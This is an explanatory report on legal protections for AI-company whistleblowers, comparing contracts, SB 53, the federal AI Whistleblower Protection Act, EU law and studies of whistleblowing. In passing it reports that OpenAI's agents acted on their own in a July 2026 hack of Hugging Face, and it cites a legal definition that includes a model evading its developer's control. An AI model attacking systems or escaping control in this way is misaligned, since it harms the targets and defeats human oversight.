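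Grassley (2024) then asked Altman how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and how often OpenAI had agreed. The answer would have shown only part of the consent rule's effect, because many employees would presumably never ask if doing so meant telling the company they planned to report it.

### What each restraint forbids

Non-disclosure agreements, non-disparagement agreements and trade-secret law restrict different things. A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing an employer's confidential information, even to praise the employer. In the hypothetical case, a tester who had signed one could not reveal the pathogen result.

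A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even when the critic relies only on public facts. It would stop the tester from writing an article that called the company's published safety framework weak.

Trade-secret law applies even to someone who has not signed a confidentiality agreement. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights and training methods are clear examples, while a test result showing that a model is dangerous is a more arguable one. An employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can be sued and sometimes criminally charged.

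Removing the ban on criticism leaves the other two in place, so an employee may be free to say that a company is careless but have no safe way to share the evidence. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy to be allowed to say so, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI fired him and two colleagues in autumn 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, and the three call that reason a pretext.

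### What the exceptions permit

The broadest exception to trade-secret law is in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It gives immunity for a disclosure that meets three conditions:

- The employee makes it in confidence.
- It goes to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer.
- Its sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

(A separate provision covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit.) The word "suspected" means the employee need not turn out to be right, but "solely" means he can have no other purpose in disclosing the information. In *Unum Group v. Loftus*, a 2016 Massachusetts case, an employee had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. The judge refused to dismiss the company's trade-secret claim at an early stage because the employee had not yet shown what he meant to do with the documents.

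The immunity doesn't cover a report about a danger that breaks no law, or a disclosure to a journalist or an outside safety researcher. It also applies only to liability under trade-secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of a non-disclosure agreement. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality contracts, but an employer that doesn't loses only the right to extra damages and legal fees if it later sues that employee under the Act.

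SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule through a contract's wording alone. The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. KBR had warned witnesses in its internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC fined KBR $130,000, although it knew of nobody the warning had stopped from coming forward. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million over agreements with its clients.

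The rule also applies to companies that are not listed on a stock exchange, so OpenAI had to obey it. Its weakness is that it covers only securities matters. If the company in the invented case had told investors that it followed its safety framework, the tester could report that statement to the SEC as possibly misleading. If it had told investors nothing about safety, the pathogen result alone would probably not be a securities matter.

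Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents employees from reporting suspected violations of any law to the government or to a manager. LawAI warns that the same wording, in an early version of SB 53, probably wouldn't cover an individual non-disclosure agreement that wasn't part of a wider company policy. The final text of SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent reporting, but only for the safety staff and the kinds of report that the law covers.

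Another California law, in force since 2022, bars employers from using exit agreements to stop people from disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace", which include harassment and any other conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. The law does not limit disclosure to officials, so it may let a former employee tell a reporter about a crime. But it grew out of harassment cases, and it is unclear whether it covers a breach of an AI safety framework. It also gives departing staff at least five business days to consult a lawyer, which is only slightly shorter than OpenAI's seven-day deadline.

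The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would stop companies from using contracts to waive the protections it creates. LawAI recommends wording from an existing securities law, under which no "agreement, policy form, or condition of employment" can waive an employee's rights. Sayidali and colleagues praise the federal proposals for barring clauses that force future disputes into private arbitration. The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even where nobody had broken a law, so contracts could not waive protection for reporting many of the lawful dangers that the other exceptions miss. But protection for reporting to officials would not make it safe to give confidential documents to the press.

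A bar on waivers is also milder than Rule 21F-17, because it only makes a clause unenforceable, while the rule lets the SEC fine a company for writing one. If the only consequence is that a judge ignores the clause, a company loses little by leaving it in and hoping that employees believe it.

### One agreement in three versions

Suppose that a tester in the invented case resigns, and the company offers an exit agreement that forbids disclosing confidential information or criticising the company. The agreement could deal with exceptions in three ways:

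- It has no exception.
- It has a general clause: nothing in the agreement limits disclosures "as permitted by law".
- It has an explicit exception. The tester may report a suspected violation, or a serious danger to the public, to any government agency or to a lawyer, in confidence and without telling the company. The tester may also criticise the company on the basis of public information.

The tester has also learned that the new model gives excellent instructions for making conventional explosives, a danger LawAI uses to show how narrow SB 53 is. Assume the company has said nothing false about this danger and has broken no law.

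| What the tester wants to do | No exception | "As permitted by law" | Explicit exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell California's attorney general that the company broke its safety framework | The agreement forbids it, but state law should override the agreement | Allowed, though the tester has to know the law | Allowed in plain words |
| Tell the SEC that the company misled investors about safety | The agreement forbids it, and the clause itself breaks Rule 21F-17 | Allowed, though the tester has to know the rule | Allowed in plain words |
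| Tell a state official about the explosives | Forbidden, with no clear override | Probably still forbidden | Allowed |
| Give a reporter the unpublished pathogen results | Forbidden, and possibly a trade-secret violation too | Probably still forbidden | Forbidden |
| Write that the published framework is weak | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

The general clause gives the tester almost no new rights, because it allows only what the law already protected. It does show that exceptions exist, which may prompt a careful reader to consult a lawyer. The explicit exception goes further by covering a danger that breaks no law. The company has also agreed to the disclosure in advance, so it should have trouble claiming later that the tester stole a trade secret.

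An unenforceable clause can deter because an employee may have to pay to find out that it is unenforceable. Let s be the chance that the company acts on the clause, c the tester's legal costs, p the chance that the tester then loses, and E the equity at stake. The expected loss from speaking is

s(c + pE).

The law protects the tester's report to the attorney general under every version of the agreement. If c is $200,000 and E is $2 million, a tester whose agreement has no exception might put s at 30% and p at 10%, which gives an expected loss of $120,000. The general clause might lower s to 20% and the loss to $80,000. An explicit exception might lower both s and p to 1%, and the loss to $2,200. These probabilities are invented, but the formula shows why certainty about winning does not eliminate the expected loss. If p were zero under the agreement with no exception, the tester would still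 expect to lose $60,000 in legal costs.

Equity makes this worse. A company normally has to sue to enforce a contract, but if it controls who can sell its shares, it can leave a critic out of the next tender offer, and the critic has to sue to contest that.

The best evidence on unenforceable clauses comes from non-compete agreements, which forbid employees to join a rival. In a 2020 study based on a survey of 11,500 American workers, Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara found that non-competes were associated with less movement between jobs, even in states whose courts would not enforce them. Workers in those states often cited the agreement as an important reason for turning down a competitor's offer, especially if they thought a lawsuit was likely. Unenforceable clauses plausibly deter reports of danger at least as strongly as they deter job changes, because people who report a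 danger usually gain nothing personally.

### What companies promise their own staff

Companies could solve much of this themselves by writing better agreements, and some have started to. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, gives staff an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that they can report to government agencies. The Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

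Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024 one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, said the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy added that no such clause would prevent staff from raising safety concerns publicly or from revealing that the clause existed. It also promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a way to bring a report to the board if it concerned the official in charge of the policy.

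On paper, Anthropic's 2024 promise about public criticism was more specific than a general assurance that staff may go to the authorities. Anyone could read OpenAI's policy, so it was more useful to someone who wanted to know the whole procedure.

How easily a company could withdraw these promises depends on their form. OpenAI would struggle to enforce a ban on criticism against people it has told in writing that the ban no longer binds them, because courts often hold a company to a promise that others have relied on. Removing the clause from standard exit paperwork gives future leavers less protection, because OpenAI could put it back. On tender offers, OpenAI gave Vox only a forecast that didn't mention critics. It said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that "we don't expect that to change".

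Anthropic can revise its policy at any time, as it did when it dropped its general pledge to pause. One of these promises is now harder to abandon, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for safety staff. No similar law backs a promise that employees may criticise the company in public. An employee who wants a firmer guarantee needs it in a signed contract that the company can't change alone.

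### The case for secrecy, and a secure channel

AI companies have better reasons for secrecy than most employers, because leaked model weights or a detailed transcript of a pathogen test could give a dangerous ability to people who would misuse it. A law that protected every disclosure would also give a legal defence to thieves and to employees working for foreign governments.

These are good reasons to forbid employees from publishing weights and dangerous instructions. They don't justify a ban on criticism based on public information, because repeating what is already public reveals no secret. They are also a weak objection to confidential reports, because the tester can use the framework, the test scores and the memo approving the release to show that the company broke its promise, without copying the model or describing how to make a pathogen.

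To check the report, an official will eventually need more than that. LawAI proposes a designated government office or hotline, run by an agency that already handles sensitive information about AI security. Congress could make this the only protected route, which would ease companies' fears about trade secrets. The office could first receive a short description through an encrypted system. Trained staff could then inspect the transcripts on the company's premises, so no dangerous file would have to leave the building.

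American intelligence agencies have had a channel like this for decades, and their secrets are at least as sensitive as those of AI developers. Under a 1998 law, an employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. But in 2019, the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine that the inspector general had judged credible. Congress received it about three weeks late, after a public dispute.

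A secure channel fails its purpose if a single official can block a report. An AI office could avoid this by sending each report to two recipients, such as a federal agency and a congressional committee, and by giving the employee a dated reply. If neither answered in time, the law could protect a public statement that described the danger without technical details. This protection would be a narrower version of the Right to Warn letter's last principle, and employees would not have to guess when the official process had failed.

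Companies can also name outsiders to whom staff may speak. In autumn 2026 Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except for categories it said had a high risk of leaking, such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models). That exclusion makes commercial sense, but some safety concerns are about architectures. The three researchers OpenAI fired had warned internally that new designs could make models harder to understand or control, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Under Anthropic's terms, an employee with the same worry could not give METR the design that caused it. A secure government office could receive the design without revealing it to a rival.

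## Who is protected for reporting what, and to whom

Whether someone can safely report a danger to a government office depends on who is reporting, what the report is about and which office receives it. If the law doesn't cover one of these, the employer may be free to retaliate. California, New York, Illinois and the EU set different limits, and Congress has not passed a law for AI staff.

The table compares five laws in force with the federal bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code and the general laws of New York and Illinois cover workers in every industry. Section 1107.1, which SB 53 added to the Labor Code, applies only to frontier developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets the protection that member states must provide in their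 own laws. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

| Law | Persons | Subjects | Recipients | Required belief | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees of any employer | A violation of federal, state or local law | Any government or law enforcement agency; a manager; a colleague able to investigate or correct the problem | Reasonable cause to believe | Damages, legal fees, injunction, penalty of up to $10,000 |
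| California, section 1107.1 (SB 53) | Safety staff of frontier developers ("covered employees") | A danger from a catastrophic risk; a violation of SB 53 | The attorney general; a federal authority; a manager; a covered colleague able to investigate or correct the problem | Reasonable cause to believe | Injunction and legal fees, on top of other California remedies |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A violation of federal law; a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; a security lapse that could allow theft of advanced AI | Regulators; law enforcement; members and committees of Congress; managers and colleagues able to act | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensatory damages, legal fees |
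| EU Directive, for the AI Act | Employees, contractors and their staff, board members, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants | A breach of the AI Act | The employer's channel; national authorities; the EU's AI Office; the public in limited cases | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | Interim relief and full compensation, under national law |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees; individual contractors | A violation of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor; a public body, normally after an attempt to tell the employer | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
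| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees, including many people whom a company calls contractors | A violation of state or federal law; a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety | Government agencies; courts; supervisors, officers and directors | Good-faith belief | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, damages of up to $10,000, a $10,000 penalty |

Which law applies depends mostly on where a person works. A researcher in San Francisco can't rely on New York's broader law, and a European court could probably do little for someone who loses a job in California.

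### California's two tiers

All employees of a frontier developer, including those in sales or accounts, are protected if they report a violation of SB 53, because section 1102.5 protects reports of any illegal conduct. Only a covered employee is protected for reporting a catastrophic risk that involves no illegal conduct. SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

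It is unclear how many people that includes. One kind of critical safety incident in the Labor Code is unauthorised access to model weights that leads to property damage. The separate list of incidents that developers must report to the state covers such access only if it leads to death or injury. LawAI points out that everyone in information security works to prevent that kind of access, so the definition could include a large share of a company's staff. It could also include only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may eventually decide, but employees have to guess whether they are protected before they report.

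Employees may not know whether the law applies to their employer, because developers don't always publish how much computing power they use. By LawAI's count in January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers, though the number has probably grown since.

Neither tier covers independent contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. Some may qualify anyway, because the Labor Code generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show otherwise. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one developer on a long contract could argue in court that they are an employee. The contractor would have to win that argument before the court considered retaliation.

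The tiers also differ in who may receive a report. An employee may report a violation of law to any government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. For catastrophic risks that break no law, section 1107.1 lists the attorney general and "a federal authority", but not the Office of Emergency Services. LawAI thinks "a federal authority" may not include members of Congress. Neither section protects an employee who goes to the press.

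### More than fifty people, in one incident

A danger counts as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material, and the developer's work on the model or use of it would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm would be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count.
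- All of that harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would do one of three things. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

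The definition excludes information already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that such activity can still be dangerous, citing atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

The threshold applies to how large the disaster could be, not to the expected number of deaths. A 2% chance of 1,000 deaths, or 20 expected deaths, could qualify if a court considered 2% a material risk. A near-certainty of 45 deaths with no serious injuries would not qualify.

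The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up case by case. LawAI warns that a model could threaten hundreds of lives at different times and through separate channels without creating a reportable catastrophic risk. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who has compared SB 53 with the federal bill, gives the example of an employee who learns that a chatbot fosters emotional attachment and contributes to psychotic episodes. Such harm doesn't come from a single incident and isn't one of the three listed kinds. Gantt thinks the federal bill would cover it as a danger to public health.

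The list also leaves out many attacks that people direct. If a criminal uses a model to shut down hospital networks, LawAI reads SB 53 as excluding the attack, however many people die. The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 was closer to a listed kind, since OpenAI's agents acted on their own. But an OpenAI employee who had foreseen it would also have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. (If the company had already broken SB 53, the employee could have reported that instead.)

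Sayidali and colleagues use the same hack to argue for the federal bill's "substantial and specific danger" test. For decades, federal law has protected government employees who report such dangers, and courts have not read the phrase as requiring a catastrophe.

The bill's version is narrower, however, because it protects a report of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete those words, because a company could point to any response, even a superficial one, and argue that the law did not protect the report. They say the employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. That probably overstates the burden, since the bill requires only a reasonable belief that a violation exists. But company lawyers could still argue over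 the phrase, and an employee often can't see everything the company has done in response.

The bill has no such qualification for reports about security. A worker could report any lapse that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art system, without having to estimate casualties or damage.

### After the company retaliates

Suppose a covered employee reports a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, and three weeks later the company dismisses the employee for mishandling confidential files. A lawsuit under SB 53 would have two steps:

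1. The employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. It need not have been the main reason.
2. The company must then show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. That is a much higher standard. If the company had only warned other people who mishandled files in the same way, it would struggle to meet it.

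Section 1102.5 and the federal bill use the same two steps. EU law is more favourable to the employee, who has to show only that they made a report and then suffered harm. The employer must then prove that it had proper grounds. In New York and Illinois, an employer can defend itself by showing that it acted for other reasons, without meeting California's higher standard.

The first step is hardest when managers leave no written record of their motives. Since 2024, California has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected conduct. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend the same presumption for AI whistleblowers generally. SB 53 has no such presumption for reports of catastrophic risks that break no law, so the employee in this example could use the three-week gap only as evidence of retaliation.

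**Injunctions.** A lawsuit can take years, but a California judge can order a company to stop retaliating before the case is decided. The employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must also consider whether refusing the order would deter other covered employees from using their rights. The order stays in force if the company appeals. The company may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

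**Damages.** SB 53 lets a court award legal fees to a successful employee. Luskin criticizes it for not mentioning back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and expects further lawsuits over what an employee can recover. But SB 53 adds to the remedies in other California laws rather than replacing them, and Luskin also notes that California courts already let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy. An employee therefore has a good chance of recovering lost pay, but may first have to argue over which legal route allows it.

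LawAI puts the fine for violating California's whistleblower protections at $10,000 per violation, an amount SB 53 did not raise. Large frontier developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so each fine is at most about 0.002% of a year's revenue. SB 53's $1 million cap applies to failures such as not publishing a framework, not to retaliation. The threat of damages and a public lawsuit is likely to deter a company more than the fine.

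An employee who wins a case under the federal bill would get their old job back with full seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The size of the award depends heavily on whether a court counts equity as pay. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it equity. For an engineer with that pay who is out of work for two years, the doubled award would be about $2.2 million if back pay includes equity and about $1.1 million if it includes only salary. The smaller award would only match the salary and equity the engineer lost. Ganz and Koch think existing case law makes recovery of equity likely, but they want Congress to state explicitly that back pay includes it.

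An employee would have to complain to the Department of Labor first, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill allows up to six years to go to court. But its complaint procedure comes from an aviation safety law that allows only 90 days to file the initial complaint, and the bill does not clearly extend that period. An employee who relied on the six years might miss the deadline for the initial complaint.

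Gitau and colleagues also want civil fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, and early injunctions. The aviation procedure already provides part of what an early injunction would, because it lets the department order an employee reinstated before the case ends. Delay can be decisive for staff on work visas, because losing a job can also mean losing the right to stay in the country. Gitau and colleagues therefore want the bill to explicitly forbid retaliation through a person's immigration status.

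### The anonymous channel

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to give covered employees a way to report catastrophic risks and violations anonymously inside the company. The company must send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused in a report.

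The quarterly rule makes it harder for a manager to suppress a report, and harder for directors to claim later that they knew nothing. The monthly update helps an employee decide whether to wait or go to the attorney general. SB 53 doesn't require the employee to try the internal channel first.

Even a large company can offer only limited anonymity to someone who reports a secret that few people know. In the invented case, about thirty people knew about the pathogen result, and a report that quoted the test logs would narrow the possible sources to the handful who had read them. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify the person who made the report. The law also does not require the reporting channel to be independent of the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

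The channel also has a looser standard of belief than the ban on retaliation. Anyone who believes in good faith that there is a danger may use the channel, but the ban covers only those with reasonable cause for their belief. An employee who made a sincere but mistaken report for weak reasons could therefore have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company worked out who wrote it and retaliated.

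Employers must notify covered employees of their rights, either through workplace postings or in writing once a year. Employees can also call the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline, but SB 53 sets no deadline for the state to reply. Ganz and Koch point out that the EU directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. They argue that without such deadlines, employees tend to assume nothing will happen and so don't report.

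### Three employees with something to report

A safety researcher in San Francisco concludes that a new model could help a small group carry out a chemical attack that would kill about 40 people. The company's framework permits the release, and nothing the company has published is false. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect the researcher, because the company has broken no law. The researcher is a covered employee under section 1107.1, and help with chemical weapons is one of the listed risks, but 40 deaths fall below the statute's threshold.

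The researcher may still qualify, because serious injuries count towards the total, and a chemical attack that killed 40 people would probably seriously injure more than ten others. The estimate is also uncertain. If the toll could plausibly reach 200, the researcher may have reasonable cause to believe that the risk is catastrophic. A report that included the injuries and the range would therefore be much safer to send than one with only the central estimate of 40 deaths.

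In New York or Illinois, the researcher would not have to estimate casualties. LawAI notes that New York's law covers significant harm to even one person. A New York employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to an official, unless the danger is imminent and serious. The federal bill would protect the researcher if they reasonably believed the company had failed to respond properly. In the EU, the researcher would have to identify a breach of the AI Act. Releasing the model without adequate safeguards could be one, since the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

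If a freelance tester hired by a developer found that an unreleased model could guide a user through making enough nerve agent to kill hundreds, the danger would meet every threshold in SB 53. But SB 53 protects only employees, and the tester wouldn't be one unless a court decided otherwise. The federal bill would cover the tester, as would New York's law if the tester worked there. Illinois law would probably cover the tester if they worked under the developer's direction on its ordinary business.

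Many outside testers work for a separate evaluation organisation, often under an unpaid partnership with the developer. Gitau and colleagues point out that the federal bill would not protect these testers against the developer, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work. The bill might stop the evaluation organisation from dismissing a tester, but the developer could still cut off the tester's access or stop working with the organisation. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

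The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies, had a similar gap. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the complainant worked for a subsidiary. Congress later added subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that the law also covered contractors' employees. The EU directive already covers people who work for contractors and suppliers, so it would give this tester the clearest protection.

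An engineer on a large developer's payments team in California might read internal messages showing that the company never ran a biological risk test described in its published system card. The engineer isn't a covered employee and may know nothing about biology. But SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so section 1102.5 protects a report to the attorney general, the Office of Emergency Services or a manager.

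The messages should give the engineer the reasonable cause that section 1102.5 requires. Under a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling, the section also protects a report to a manager who already knows about the wrongdoing. The engineer may not have access to the company's anonymous channel, though, since SB 53 guarantees it only to covered employees.

The federal bill might help this engineer less than California law does, because the bill covers only violations of federal law. The engineer would have to argue that the false claim also deceived consumers or investors. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws too. In the EU, a false claim to the public may not breach the AI Act, but giving the AI Office misleading information in response to a formal request would.

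California thus protects the engineer well, the researcher uncertainly and the freelance tester badly, although the tester may know of the worst danger.

### Is SB 53's protection an illusion?

Luskin calls SB 53 "all but unusable for whistleblowers" because its terms would make lawsuits long and expensive. The San Francisco Public Press argues that the law gives a misleading impression of broad protection. It compared SB 53 with federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and found that SB 53 protected fewer people in narrower circumstances. It traces the smaller protected group to amendments in early September 2025, which limited protection to staff in safety roles instead of all employees, contractors, officers and board members. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, had backed an early draft but called the narrowing "concerning".

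The statute uses critical safety incidents to define who is covered. A covered employee may report a catastrophic danger before it harms anyone, and any employee may report a violation such as a missing or false document. Part of the newspaper's charge is therefore mistaken, because it treats those incidents as the only things an employee may report and concludes that someone must usually have died or been injured first. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, was roughly right when he told the newspaper that protection applies "before or after" harm.

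Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. SB 53 requires reasonable cause, not proof, but her objection still has some merit because AI risks are hard to quantify and an employee who misjudges the threshold can lose the protection.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower scope. He said that protecting too many people would mean more people might use the law unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took companies' concern for their trade secrets seriously. But SB 53 already limits who may receive a report, so contractors, if protected, could report only to the same officials and managers. The aviation, motor vehicle and rail laws protect contractors.

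Wiener defends SB 53 by saying it protects reports of unsafe practices that break no law, which he called "a very bold new step". The Public Press replies that the transport laws and California's health care law did this years earlier. SB 53 goes further than section 1102.5, but only for safety staff who report very large dangers.

LawAI takes a more balanced view, crediting SB 53 with greatly increasing the number of safety problems that employees can report but calling its whistleblower protections only a partial success. "Illusory" fairly describes what the law offers an independent contractor, or a payments engineer worried about a danger that breaks no law, but not what it offers an employee who can show that the company lied or broke its own framework.

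### How far the federal bill has come

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. A fourth Democrat joined later. The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labor committee rather than the Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs. Twenty-two groups wrote to the labor committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In May 2026 the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed the May 2025 referral as the last action.

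Grassley then tried to bypass the committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

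In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent before Congress went into recess, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The procedure skips the usual debate and vote, but any senator can block it (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*, reporting on a different bill). Grassley's attempt failed. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, but it is not clear whether Grassley's was one of them.

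On 5 November, Legal 500 still described the bill as pending. If Congress does not pass it before 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

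## Do protected employees come forward, and does it help?

Even a strong law against retaliation achieves little if employees stay silent or officials don't act on what they hear. David Lochridge, who had legal protection and used it, was director of marine operations at OceanGate, an American company building a submersible to visit the wreck of the Titanic. In January 2018 he gave his managers a report warning that nobody had properly tested the hull, and the company fired him. He complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles such retaliation claims, and OSHA passed his safety concerns to the Coast Guard. OceanGate then sued him. He dropped his complaint after about ten months, before OSHA had finished investigating. In June 2023 the hull collapsed during a dive and killed all five people aboard.

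Lochridge noticed the danger, decided to speak and reached a federal agency, but the process failed after that. The table shows the same stages for a tester in the invented pathogen case.

| Stage | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The tester sees that the result is dangerous | Nobody runs the test, or very few people see the result |
| Deciding | The tester judges that speaking is worth the risk | The tester fears retaliation, feels loyal to colleagues or doubts that it would help |
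| Reporting | The tester tells someone the law lists as a recipient | The tester picks a recipient outside the law, such as a journalist |
| Being understood | An official sees why the result matters | Nobody in the office can interpret the test logs |
| Investigation | The state obtains the logs and the release memo | The office lacks staff, or the company stalls |
| Remedy | The company adds the safeguards | The company has broken no rule, or the model is already in use |

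Suppose the chances of getting through these stages are 90%, 30%, 80%, 50%, 50% and 50%, which multiply to a 2.7% chance that the danger leads to a remedy. If legal protection doubled the chance that the tester decides to speak, the overall chance would rise to 5.4%. If the state instead hired experts who raised the chances of understanding and investigating the report from 50% to 80% each, it would rise to 6.9%. The figures are invented, but they show why a law that affects only the employee's decision can disappoint.

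### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked at what happened to people who reported wrongdoing in other fields. They picked 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, an American support group, and one from Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each, they spent 90 to 180 minutes on interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the employer, the wrongdoing and how the report unfolded. They left a field blank when the evidence was unclear, so many of their results are ranges.

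At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to act partly for moral reasons. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Half reported first to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% took their final report to an outsider. Most first spoke up within a year of discovering the wrongdoing.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and employers unjustly dismissed 20% to 30%. At least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%.

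These figures describe people who became known for speaking up. As Beri and Baker acknowledge, the lists contain only successful reports and favour famous ones, which probably explains why just 13% of the sample sought anonymity. The sample is also small. Even if its 30 people were a random sample of all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation among them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 39% to 73%.

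The sample can't show how many people stayed silent. Those 30 could have come from 40 people who knew of serious wrongdoing or from 4,000. It also can't show how strongly fear deters reporting. Fear was a factor for at least 43% of them, but they all came forward anyway, and a threat that silenced everyone would never appear in the data.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Studies that start from the wrongdoing avoid part of this problem. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who brought each one to light. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each.

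Employees were an important source, but others exposed about five in six of the frauds. Journalists and short sellers can study a company's accounts, but outsiders have much less to examine when an AI model is unreleased. Employees might therefore matter more in AI, because fewer other people could notice a problem.

The 216 cases exclude frauds that nobody discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, estimates that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. The estimate comes from comparing the frauds that surfaced at former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with those at other companies. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny.

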